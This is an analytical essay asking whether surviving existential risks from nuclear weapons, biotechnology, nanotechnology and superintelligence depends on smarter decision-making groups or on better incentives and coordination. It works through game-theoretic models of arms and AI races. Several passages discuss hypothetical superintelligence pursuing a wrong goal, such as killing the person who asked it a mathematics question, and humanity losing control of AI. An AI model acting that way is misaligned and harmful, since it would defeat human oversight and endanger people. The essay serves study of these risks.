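# Do existential risks from advanced technology require unusually capable decision-making groups?

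## The argument and what its terms mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could become. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in roughly those words in *Existential Risks* (2002), and judged that the greatest such risks of the next couple of centuries come from advanced technology rather than nature. People decide what to do with technology, mostly in groups such as laboratory teams, company boards and cabinets. Some writers have concluded that humanity's survival depends on how intelligent those groups are.

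Émile P. Torres, a scholar of existential risk who then wrote as Phil Torres, stated this in an especially strong form in 2016. In HuffPost's *The Collective Intelligence of Women Could Save the World*, Torres named nuclear weapons, biotechnology, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence as the sources of today's greatest existential risks. Torres wrote that humanity can overcome all of them, but that doing so "will require the smartest groups working together for the common good of human survival". The article was a short popular piece on a platform where contributors posted freely, and it did not lay out the reasoning step by step. The reasoning runs roughly as follows.

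1. Certain technologies could end civilisation, or humanity itself.
2. Whether they do so depends on decisions that groups make.
3. Groups of ordinary ability will not decide well enough.
4. What those groups lack is intelligence, as opposed to good motives, time or a reason to cooperate.
5. People know how to raise a group's intelligence.

If all five hold, survival requires making the relevant groups smarter, and there is a way to do it.

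Torres argues at length only for the last premise. The support is an experiment described in a 2010 *Science* paper, which reported that groups have a general intelligence of their own and linked it to members' social sensitivity, even turn-taking in conversation and the proportion of women. Torres therefore recommends that men stop interrupting and monopolising discussions, and that conferences include more women. Torres supports the claim that the technologies are dangerous only with a list in this article, but defended it in other writing. Torres does not defend the claim that outcomes depend on groups, though it perhaps needs little defence.

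The two premises in the middle are assumptions, and the argument depends mostly on them. Torres reasons that if the experiment is right, groups working on existential risk "are not nearly as intelligent as they could be", and calls the shortage of women scholars an existential emergency. But a group can fall short of its best and still be good enough for humanity to survive. To show that present groups are not good enough, Torres would have to say how much ability survival takes and show that they have less.

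The argument also shifts from one kind of group to another. As evidence of a shortfall, Torres cites a random sample of 40 members of a Facebook group on existential risk, which included 3 women, and similar imbalances at research institutes. These people study the dangers but do not command missiles or run virus laboratories, so making their groups smarter would help only if the people who do those things listened to them. The sentence about the smartest groups also contains a second condition, that they work "for the common good", which Torres does not argue for. This condition matters because a brilliant group working for its own side might not help at all.

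A more scholarly version of the argument avoids some of these gaps. In *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yang and Sandberg (2023) argue that the outcomes of many risks, if not all, "hinge on the performance of human groups". Containing a pandemic, they note, takes simultaneous changes in individual habits, scientific research and national policy. They object to treating such problems purely as game-theoretic coordination failures, because game-theoretic models usually have few kinds of agents and fixed rules, and because the approach dwells on what goes wrong when people fail to cooperate. They prefer to ask how a group can process scattered information effectively to reach common goals. But when the parties have different goals, as rival states often do, processing information better may not settle their dispute.

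### Four technologies and the decisions they demand

The premise that these technologies could end civilisation needs some care, because ending civilisation is different from ending the species. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the evidence, concludes that several much-discussed threats could cause a global catastrophe but would be unlikely to kill everyone on their own. The premise can still hold, because Bostrom's definition covers permanent collapse as well as extinction, but it is less secure than a list of dangers suggests.

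**Nuclear weapons.** Nine states held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026 and kept 2,100 to 2,200 of them on high operational alert, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The main route from a nuclear war to a worldwide disaster is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and crops fail. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one team's estimate that over five billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States, and another team's model with less soot and milder effects. Governments make two quite different kinds of decision about nuclear weapons. In a crisis, a few people must judge very quickly whether an attack is real and how to respond. Matt Korda, a researcher at SIPRI, warns that one can no longer assume leaders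 in the more authoritarian nuclear states will get accurate data or act rationally at such moments. Over years, governments decide how many weapons to build and which limits to accept. The New START treaty, which limited Russian and American strategic arms, expired in February 2026 and has no successor.

In **biotechnology**, including synthetic biology, decisions are spread across many laboratories. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. They then published the work. This involved at least two decisions, whether to run the experiment and whether to publish the method, and neither was made by a government cabinet. The decision can also be not to do the research. In 2024, as ÓhÉigeartaigh recounts, a group of leading biologists called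 for a halt to research towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules have the opposite handedness to those of all known life and which might therefore evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Such a halt works only if everyone able to do the research observes it.

The **nanotechnology** Bostrom feared was a robot the size of a bacterium that copies itself, feeds on organic matter and could consume the biosphere. He put its deliberate misuse first in a list, ordered roughly by probability, of ways humanity might suddenly die out. No such machine exists. According to the essay *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea, forecast in 1986 that molecular assemblers would arrive within 30 years, which meant by 2016, the year of Torres's article. These assemblers would work something like fast, atomically precise printers.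 Critics including the physicist Richard Jones and the chemist Richard Smalley disputed Drexler's proposals, and Drexler told the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that they had misunderstood his work. According to the Foresight Institute's *Atomically precise manufacturing as the future of nanotechnology*, Drexler came to regard self-replicating assemblers as neither necessary nor desirable.

Real work at this scale is impressive and very slow. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States trained an AI system to move individual molecules with the tip of a microscope. Techno-Science's *Esta IA constrói um material, molécula por molécula* reports that their test structure had 37 molecules and took about 900 operations over more than 25 hours, and that a human operator still had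 to repair the tip occasionally. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024) describe the field as still in its early stages and complain that older, speculative papers dominate its literature. No group has ever had to manage a self-replicating nanomachine, so the technology cannot count as evidence that ordinary groups fail. Groups would have to decide how to regulate it in advance, based on a forecast, and the best-known forecast was wrong about the date.

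**Artificial superintelligence** would be a machine whose intellect greatly exceeds that of any human being. Nobody has built one, but less capable forerunners exist, and the record of the companies that make them can be examined. Bostrom worried that designers might give such a machine the wrong goal. In his example, a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. Developers must decide what to build, how to test it and when to stop, and governments must decide whether to restrain them. Experts disagree about the danger. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more.

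Groups may need different skills to judge a radar warning, decline to publish a paper, regulate a machine that does not yet exist, and specify a goal for a system more intelligent than its makers.

### What "capable" could mean

When someone says that only capable groups can manage these dangers, the word may stand for at least four things.

It may mean that the members have high IQs. An IQ is a score that summarises how well a person does across many mental tests. Torres rejects this meaning, though most people would think of it first. The 2010 experiment, led by Anita Woolley, found no strong link between the members' average intelligence and the group's.

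"Unusually capable" may mean having a high c factor. If groups that do well at one task also tend to do well at others, a statistician can extract a single number that captures the tendency. Woolley and her colleagues called that number c, by analogy with g, the general factor in individual intelligence. This is the sense that Torres's evidence bears on.

A group may also be capable in the sense that it judges accurately. Its forecasts come true about as often as it expects, and it notices warnings and weighs them properly. A group can easily have this ability without a high c factor, because a crowd can forecast well without working as a team. In a prediction market, for example, people bet on events and the price combines what they know, even if they never speak to each other. Yang and Sandberg cite an experiment in which such a market predicted rates of epidemic disease better than an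 extrapolation of past trends did.

Finally, "capable" may mean whatever produces good decisions. On this reading, the claim that survival requires capable groups cannot be false. A committee with modest IQs, a low c factor and a poor forecasting record would count as capable if it averted a war because its rules forced it to wait a day, and a committee of geniuses would count as incapable if it started the war. Because the claim fits any outcome, it cannot help anyone decide whom to appoint or what to change. Yang and Sandberg do not define collective intelligence by success, but they note that some researchers call groups intelligent when they act in ways that *seem* intelligent to an observer. An observer who already knows the outcome will easily see intelligence in the groups that survived.

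Torres's conclusion follows only if "intelligence" keeps one meaning throughout the argument, but different premises are plausible under different meanings. The premise that ordinary groups will not decide well enough is most plausible when "ordinary" just means "liable to decide badly". The premise that people know how to raise a group's intelligence has experimental support when "intelligence" means the c factor. If it means the c factor throughout, whether groups with an ordinary c factor are too weak to manage nuclear weapons is an open empirical question, which the 2010 experiment did not test. The same goes for IQ and for forecasting accuracy. Someone can measure each of the three before a group makes its decision, so evidence could overturn a claim based on any of them.

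### Necessary, binding or merely helpful

The claim also comes in different strengths. The strongest version is that humanity cannot survive these risks without exceptional group intelligence. Torres's "will require" reads this way, as does the Effective Altruism Forum post *Are all existential risks equivalent to a lack of general collective intelligence?*, which says that some problems, including making an artificial general intelligence safe, cannot be reliably solved without "general collective intelligence". One clear case of an ordinary group reliably managing an existential danger would refute this version, but a single lucky escape would not.

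Torres probably did not think that smarter groups were strictly necessary. Earlier the same year, *Top Three Strategies for Avoiding an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2016) picked out three especially promising strategies: creating a friendly superintelligence, enhancing human beings technologically and colonising space. Smarter groups were not on the list. Torres warned that creating any superintelligence might also pose the most formidable long-term risks, and called colonisation perhaps the most practicable of the three, partly because it needs no superintelligence and no radical enhancement. Although settling other planets would take a great many group decisions, Torres's view that dispersal might save humanity suggests that Torres did not see exceptional groups as the only way to survive.

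The weakest version of the argument is that group intelligence merely helps. Yang and Sandberg hold a similar view. They compare collective intelligence to a tightrope walker's pole, which makes a fall less likely whatever the cause, though it does not stop the wind. Bostrom also saw a strong initial case for technologies that make people "smarter individually and collectively", which he presented alongside international agreements and work on particular threats. Few people would dispute this claim, but it gives little guidance on whether to pursue smarter committees or better treaties.

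Between the two lies the claim that matters most for policy, that group intelligence is the *binding constraint*: the factor whose improvement would improve the outcome most, given the present state of the others. An invented example shows what this involves. Suppose that getting safely through some dangerous period takes three things. The people in charge must understand the danger, they must have an incentive to act on what they understand, and they must carry out the plan properly. Score these at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, and let safety be the product:

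0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36

Adding 0.1 to understanding raises safety to 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Adding it to incentives raises safety to 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.43, and adding it to execution raises safety to about 0.41. Because the factors are multiplied, the gain from raising one of them is the size of the increase times the product of the other two. The same increase therefore always helps most when it goes to the lowest factor, which here is incentives. If the scores for understanding and incentives were swapped, improving understanding would help most.

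That answer depends on the multiplication. The same scores give different advice if the factors combine in another way.

| How the factors combine | Safety at the start | Add 0.1 to understanding | Add 0.1 to incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must go right (product) | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Each makes up for the others (average) | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| The weakest decides (minimum) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
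| Any one is enough (independent safeguards) | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.992 |

If the factors are averaged, a weak factor doesn't limit the gain from improving another. If the weakest factor sets the result, greater understanding adds nothing until incentives are raised to match. If any one factor is enough by itself, the best step is to perfect the strongest one. The best step also depends on cost. If a step in incentives costs twice as much as a step in understanding, then even when the factors are multiplied, spending the same amount on understanding does slightly more good, with a gain of 0.040 compared with 0.036 for incentives.

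The factors may also affect one another, which is probably the best argument that intelligence is the main constraint. Suppose that leaders who fully understand a danger also become more willing to accept limits, so that raising understanding from 0.9 to 1.0 also raises incentives from 0.5 to 0.55. Safety then comes to 0.44, slightly above the 0.43 from working on incentives directly. If each side instead uses its greater understanding to seek an advantage, and incentives fall to 0.45, safety stays at its original 0.36.

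## The case that only unusually capable groups will do

People have mostly learned to manage dangers by suffering from them. Bostrom lists dangerous animals, poisonous foods, car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, all of which happened often enough for societies to adjust by trial and error. Humanity by definition does not recover from an existential catastrophe, so Bostrom argues that people cannot manage these risks by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. He adds that institutions, moral norms and security policies that developed around other hazards may not suit these risks. He calls for foresight about new kinds of threat and a willingness to take decisive preventive action and make the sacrifices it requires. That willingness is closer to a motive than an ability, so by this argument decision-making groups need something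 besides intelligence.

The first atomic test was a decision that could not rely on trial and error. Some people feared beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom counts this as the first existential risk that humans created, even though physicists now know it could not have happened, because in his view a risk depends on what people know when they decide. Nobody could safely settle the question by exploding a bomb, so the people in charge had to work out the correct answer in advance.

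### Only one attempt

Engineers who build spacecraft face a milder version of the problem. The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, which is about artificial superintelligence, begins with Viking 1, a probe that NASA landed on Mars in the 1970s. The designers expected to make mistakes and knew that no technician could ever reach the probe, so they built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 the ground team sent an update to protect the ageing battery, and the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. NASA never regained contact, so it could not send a correction.

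The essay makes the same point about experience with other examples. France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along much of its border, after studying what had gone wrong in the First World War. The forts would have served well in that war. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest, which French commanders had expected to slow it long enough for them to move up their own troops. France fell before it could use what it had learned.

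The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, quoted by a reader of *Irretrievability*, disputes the comparison. He objects that needing to succeed on the first critical attempt is different from being unable to learn anything before it, and he expects experiments and ordinary trial and error to teach researchers a lot about making AI systems safe. *Irretrievability* replies that an experiment is survivable only if the system is too weak to kill everyone, and that a system strong enough to do so may behave differently. It compares relying on such experiments to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

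Both sides have a point. They disagree about how much of what people learn from weak systems applies to strong ones, and the answer probably differs between technologies. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that people have experienced milder versions of some existential risks, such as small meteor impacts, and can extrapolate from them, though he thinks most of the serious risks have no precedent. People can learn something about a catastrophic epidemic from ordinary ones, but they have nothing comparable to extrapolate from for a self-replicating nanomachine.

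### How reliable a group would have to be

A short calculation shows why the lack of second chances is so demanding. Let p be the fatal-error rate, meaning the probability that a single decision leads to an irrecoverable catastrophe, and let n be the number of such decisions that humanity has to get through. If p is the same every time and the decisions are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is

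(1 − p)^n

With a fatal-error rate of 1% per decision, the chance of surviving 100 decisions is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a 90% chance, the rate p has to be 1 − 0.9^(1/100), which is about 0.1%, or roughly one fatal error in 950 decisions. Keeping the same chance of survival over more decisions requires an even lower rate.

| Fatal-error rate | Survival over 10 decisions | Over 100 decisions | Over 1,000 decisions |
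|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Nobody knows the real value of p, and a clean record is only limited evidence about it. If p were almost 3%, about one civilisation in twenty would still get through 100 decisions unharmed, because 0.97^100 is about 0.05. A clean record of that length therefore does not rule out a rate nearly thirty times too high. Bostrom also argues that the long survival of life on Earth may be no reason to expect it to continue, because observers can only find themselves on a planet where life has survived, however rare such planets are.

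The formula assumes that decisions are independent and that p stays constant, which may make the outlook seem worse than it is. Decisions are unlikely to be independent, because the people who make them share training, doctrines and blind spots. Suppose there is an even chance that everyone's methods are sound, so that p is zero, and an even chance that they are flawed, so that p is 2%. The average is still 1%, but the chance of surviving 100 decisions is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98^100, or about 57% instead of 37%. Learning could also lower p over time. If p starts at 1% and each decision is a tenth less likely to be fatal than the one before it, the chance of survival never drops below 90%, however many decisions follow. It therefore matters a great deal whether people can learn from near misses and small-scale trials.

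The most important assumption is that every error is fatal. If safeguards catch some errors, and f is the share that get past them, the chance of survival is (1 − fp)^n. With p = 1%, n = 100 and no safeguards, that chance is 37%. Decision-makers could make a tenth as many errors, safeguards could stop nine in ten errors, or humanity could face only 10 such decisions instead of 100, perhaps because governments agree not to build a particular technology. Any one of these changes would raise the chance of survival to about 90%.

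The arithmetic shows that survival requires great reliability, but it does not show that the reliability must come from intelligence. That claim needs a separate argument. The best one may be that a capable group makes fewer mistakes, and may also design better safeguards and recognise what it should not attempt. *Irretrievability* emphasises this last ability. It argues that engineers in unforgiving fields succeed partly because they take on only what they already understand well. An aerospace engineer asked to build a contagious virus that stops people ageing would refuse, because no one has a good enough theory of how such a virus would work. But declining a project may take sound judgement more than brilliance, and it makes everyone safer only if nobody else takes the project on.

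### Why intelligence might be what is missing

One reason to blame existential risk on a lack of intelligence is that almost nobody wants the world to end. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) argued that even faceless corporations and reckless scientists need a world in which to pursue their goals, and that people who destroyed it would probably be astonished at what they had done. If he is right, error is a greater danger than malice. But this leaves out people who knowingly accept some danger in return for an advantage.

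Yudkowsky (2008) cites research on how people misjudge risks. Many people on flood plains refuse flood insurance even when it is priced far below what the risk would justify. One researcher concluded that they are "very much prisoners of their experience" and treat the worst flood they remember as the worst they need to worry about. Another study found that people's errors in estimating how common different causes of death are correlated closely with newspapers' selective reporting (0.85 and 0.89). A disaster that has never happened leaves no memories and few news reports, so people who judge risks this way will tend to underrate it. Extinction may pose a further problem, since Yudkowsky observes that people who would never dream of hurting a child may respond to an existential risk by saying that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive.

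This is good evidence that people judge unprecedented dangers badly, but weaker evidence that more intelligent people would judge them well. Bostrom cites a survey in which 94% of sociologists thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and notes that bias seems to affect even highly educated people. He also calls the research on how people estimate risk ambiguous, since at least one study suggested that the public estimates it fairly rationally. The flood-plain research concerns individuals, and a group might correct its members' biases without any of them becoming more intelligent, for instance by keeping old flood records.

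In its 2016 announcement *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*, the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian organisation that taught reasoning skills in workshops, made the more specific claim that efforts to make AI safe were "bottlenecked more by our collective epistemology" than by the number of people who endorsed the cause. Epistemology here means how people come to know things, and the Center wanted to improve both individual thinking and the social habits that let people think together. This claim about what limits AI safety work is narrow, because it ranks good thinking above more supporters but does not compare it with better incentives, treaties or safeguards.

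The Center used "good thinking" to mean something close to accurate judgement. It described its approach as "Brier-boosting", after the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A reader of the announcement pointed out that the score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it one in a million, they score 0.980 and 1.000, although the first probability was ten thousand times the second. This weakness matters a great deal for existential risk, because survival can depend on whether a fatal-error rate is 1% or 0.1%, and a group could have an excellent Brier score and still get such numbers wrong. The reader preferred a logarithmic score, which penalizes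 the more extreme forecast much more heavily.

Another reader welcomed the attention to collective thinking but saw a risk in tying it to a cause. An organisation committed to AI safety might put more pressure on people to accept the community's view that AI is dangerous, when it should help them think for themselves. This worry is fair, because a group that agrees on its conclusions beforehand is less likely to discover that they are wrong.

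### Smarter than Einstein

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, take the argument furthest. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that companies must not build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Their concern is alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people want it to. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the book's website, explains what greater intelligence would add. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think alignment is unsolvable, but they believe humans are nowhere near solving it.

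They say the shortfall arises because human researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only seems right. Medieval alchemists were sure they were close to turning lead into gold. Scientists still cling to favourite theories until experiments force them to let go, and some never do. Such overconfidence usually does little harm, but they think that with superintelligence it would kill everybody.

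Yudkowsky and Soares argue against relying on AI systems to solve the problem, as many researchers hope to do, because a system able to solve it would already be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and people could not check whether its proposal was safe. They turn instead to human beings, who already share the basic social motives of the rest of humanity. People raised "one or two steps beyond" researchers such as Einstein or John von Neumann, they write, might begin to see their own flaws accurately and correct for them. Such people would still make mistakes, but they would no longer be systematically overconfident in unfamiliar fields, and might reach the point where every idea they expected to work did.

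Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein as evidence that a mind can get far without trial and error, since he worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks confirmed it. The example is less encouraging than they suggest, because Einstein also spent much of his later life on a unified field theory that never succeeded. Even with his extraordinary intelligence, he could not reliably tell which ideas would work. They could reply that this is why they want people who go beyond Einstein. They would then be predicting how minds that do not exist would behave, and nobody can yet test whether judgement about one's own ideas improves with intelligence at that level.

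*If Anyone Builds It* presents human enhancement as the most promising of several options that deserve investment, but as very uncertain to work. The enhanced researchers would need years or decades and could not succeed during a race between companies, so governments would have to stop the development of frontier AI first. The researchers would also need a well-designed institution with good incentives, partly because a small team with such abilities might try to seize power. In *Book Review* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander describes the book itself similarly. He says its main proposal is a treaty to ban further progress in AI, with inspections of large collections of computer chips, and that it only "weakly" suggests using the decades gained to enhance human intelligence.

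*New cause area* (TsviBT, 2026) argues that human intelligence amplification deserves more resources, and favours biotechnology that would let parents make genetic choices for their future children. The forum post *FAQ* raises the objection that this may take too long. If artificial general intelligence arrives within a decade or two, brilliant people born today will still be children or will only just have started to contribute. The post grants that this is true to an extent.

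Yudkowsky and Soares say the best existing scientists are not good enough to align a superintelligence, which is about as strong a version of this position as anyone has defended. Yet on their own account, ordinary governments must agree to stop building it and enforce that agreement for decades. Without such a ban, researchers with enhanced intelligence would arrive too late, so groups of ordinary intelligence would have to manage the most urgent part of the danger.

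### Better thinking as infrastructure

The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon made an earlier and broader version of the argument in *The Ingenuity Gap* (2000). He argued that a society's problems can become harder faster than it produces practical ideas for solving them. He counted ideas for better institutions as well as better machines, so the shortage he described extends beyond a few laboratories.

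Yang and Sandberg apply a similar idea directly to global catastrophic risks. They call collective intelligence "infrastructure", meaning that it helps against many dangers at once. They compare it to a tightrope walker's pole, which makes the walker harder to tip over and can be moved slightly to restore balance after a wobble. Such general protection has an advantage over a measure like a treaty on nuclear warheads, because some of the worst dangers may be ones nobody has thought of yet.

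Yang and Sandberg see two main ways in which collective intelligence would help. One is prediction. Small, persistent groups often notice a danger before anyone else, as the geochemist Clair Patterson and his network did with the spread of lead in the environment. Scientific societies can then amplify the warning. Forecasting tournaments can combine many people's estimates, give more weight to those with good records, and put the best forecasters together in teams. Yang and Sandberg report that such methods consistently beat individual experts over the short and medium term, but acknowledge that global catastrophes are harder to forecast because they are unprecedented or leave very little data. Groups can also detect things quickly. In one experiment, a team found ten weather balloons scattered across the United States within nine hours. Its success owed as much to a clever incentive as to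 intelligence, because it rewarded people for recruiting others to the search as well as for finding balloons.

The other is adaptation once a crisis has begun. A society then needs to generate many solutions, spread the ones that work and get rapid feedback on the results. Yang and Sandberg think decentralised groups do this better than central authorities, which tend to act slowly and with less information. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the website Our World in Data gave agencies usable figures while many were struggling to get data from governments. Communities can also store what they learn, as Japanese villages did with stones that warn later generations about tsunamis.

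Adaptation of this kind is fast trial and error. It suits a pandemic, which unfolds over months and allows many partial failures, much better than it suits a nuclear launch or the release of a superintelligence. Yang and Sandberg note that people often create institutions only after a disaster, which may be unacceptable for the gravest risks, and that top-down control may be more suitable when a severe catastrophe "needs to be avoided at all costs". They also say that most research on collective intelligence concerns routine tasks such as brainstorming and medical diagnosis, and call for studies of urgent, high-stakes decisions. They therefore make a stronger case for general resilience than for surviving a danger that allows only one attempt.

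### A few groups or all of them

These writers disagree about whose intelligence needs to improve. The Center for Applied Rationality aimed at "relatively small sets of people tackling existential risk", such as AI researchers, their project managers and students planning careers in the field. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a "crack team" of enhanced researchers. Yang and Sandberg want changes across society. They object, for instance, that companies judge employees by their individual output rather than by how well they help others work together, and that a few people have overwhelming influence on social networks. The two pairs also disagree about what group members need. Yudkowsky and Soares want extraordinary individual minds, while Yang and Sandberg say that how members interact matters more than their skills and that their IQs matter much less.

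Suppose ten groups each make ten dangerous decisions, with a fatal-error rate of 1% per decision. The fatal-error formula again gives a 37% chance of survival. Making one group perfect raises it only to 40%, because the other nine still make 90 dangerous decisions. Halving the error rate of all ten groups raises it to 61%. Improving a few specialists is the better plan only if most of the dangerous decisions pass through them, or if everyone else follows their advice. Yudkowsky and Soares would meet this condition by having governments stop everyone else first. The Center's announcement did not explain how better thinking in a small community would change what happened in laboratories and governments outside it.

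## The case that incentives and coordination matter more

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb correctly calculated that it would not ignite the atmosphere. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that careful calculation had instead put the chance of burning off the atmosphere and the oceans at 1%, and that settling the matter would have taken ten more years of study. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted humanity to wait. But they would also have feared that Germany was building a bomb and that Hitler would not stop for a 1% risk, so they might have decided that testing was the lesser danger. In this scenario, the group understands the risk and may take it anyway because of what it expects another group to do.

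People who think incentives matter more than intelligence believe that much of the danger comes from competition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials in a future AI race could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival.

### Two states that understand the danger perfectly

In a collective action problem, each party gains by acting in a way that leaves all of them worse off. In a hypothetical arms race, for example, two states can each build a new weapon, and each state that builds it adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that destroys both. Each state values a catastrophe at 0. Otherwise, it values superiority over its rival at 100, equality at 80 and inferiority at 40. Both governments know these figures, and each knows that the other knows them.

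| | State B refrains | State B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State A refrains** | A gets 80, B gets 80 (no risk) | A gets 36, B gets 90 (10% risk) |
| **State A builds** | A gets 90, B gets 36 (10% risk) | A gets 64, B gets 64 (20% risk) |

The 90 represents a 90% chance of enjoying superiority, and the other figures are calculated the same way. If B refrains, A gets 80 by refraining and 90 by building. If B builds, A gets 36 by refraining and 64 by building. Building is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both build, each gets 64 instead of the 80 they would get if both refrained, and they run a one in five chance of destroying themselves. Cleverer advisers would not change this outcome, because they would make the same calculation.

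Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The economist Scott Barrett has applied it to relations between states, which have no authority above them to enforce the better outcome. Barrett (1999) writes that this lack is fatal to the collective good when the parties play the game only once.

The result depends on how dangerous the weapon is. If each builder adds 25 points of risk, building alone is worth only 75, so a state will refrain if it trusts its rival to refrain. If it expects its rival to build, it will build too, because building then gives it 40 and refraining gives it 30. If each builder adds 40 points, refraining is better whatever the rival does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a much more elaborate model. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop a technology while safety research advances at a fixed rate.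 Whenever the technology gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour in which neither firm can do better by changing only what it does. When the risk is intermediate, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and when it is high, only restraint is.

This partly supports the other side of the argument. A government that mistakes a 40-point danger for a 10-point one will build out of ignorance, and better judgement would stop it. Yudkowsky's observation that almost nobody wants the world to end is therefore strongest when the danger is extreme. Incentives better explain why rivals would accept a moderate risk, and a series of moderate risks can be as deadly as one large one.

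*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even extreme danger would probably not stop a race to artificial general intelligence, because a catastrophe that strikes everyone cancels out of the rivals' calculations about when to move. Changing one assumption in the arms race roughly shows how this can happen. Suppose the risk is the same whether one state builds or both do, because a single bad machine is enough. A state that expects its rival to build then gains no safety by holding back. Building is worth 80 times the chance of survival, and holding back is worth 40 times the same chance, so the state builds however small that chance is. Fear therefore restrains a state only if it believes that its own restraint makes the catastrophe less likely.

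People do seem to take more risks when they are losing to a rival. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on the opponent's last move and on who was ahead, and players who were behind tended more strongly to choose the unsafe option. The study concludes that safety may fail because competition changes whether a risk is worth taking, as well as because people underestimate the risk. A game is weak evidence about how cabinets behave, though a cabinet losing a real race has far more reason to take chances than a player in an experiment.

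Other writers doubt that the real payoffs favour racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, a state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the winner's advantage, so a state gains little from winning if W is small. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a rival may steal or sabotage much of a leader's advantage, and that racing raises the risk that no human group ends up in control. If these writers are right, governments that race are misjudging their own interests and need better judgement.

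### How teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competitors who all build but choose how careful to be, whereas in the arms race each side chooses whether to build. In the model, n teams race to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, set by chance between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

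A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. Teams do not mind who wins when e is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose a team gives up a small amount of safety, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win with the same precautions. On the other hand, the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss, that is, when se/μ = 1/n. Each team's safety is therefore

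s = μ/(en)

or 1, if the formula gives more than 1. Enmity lowers safety because a rival's victory hurts more. Extra teams lower it because each team is less likely to win anyway and so has less to lose by being careless. Safety rises with μ, because a high μ means that skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. If each team knows only its own capability, the less capable ones take the risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the best team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. With a lead of Δ, its safety is Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the winner accepts a 70% chance of disaster, because with any more caution it would have to worry about the runner-up cutting corners to overtake it. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

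| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always safest in this model, but the other results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger because a less capable team is unlikely to win. With e at 0.5 and μ at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. When enmity and the importance of skill are both low, public knowledge can be much safer than private knowledge. With two teams, e at 0.1 and μ at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 70% if each team knows only its own capability and 19% if both capabilities are public.

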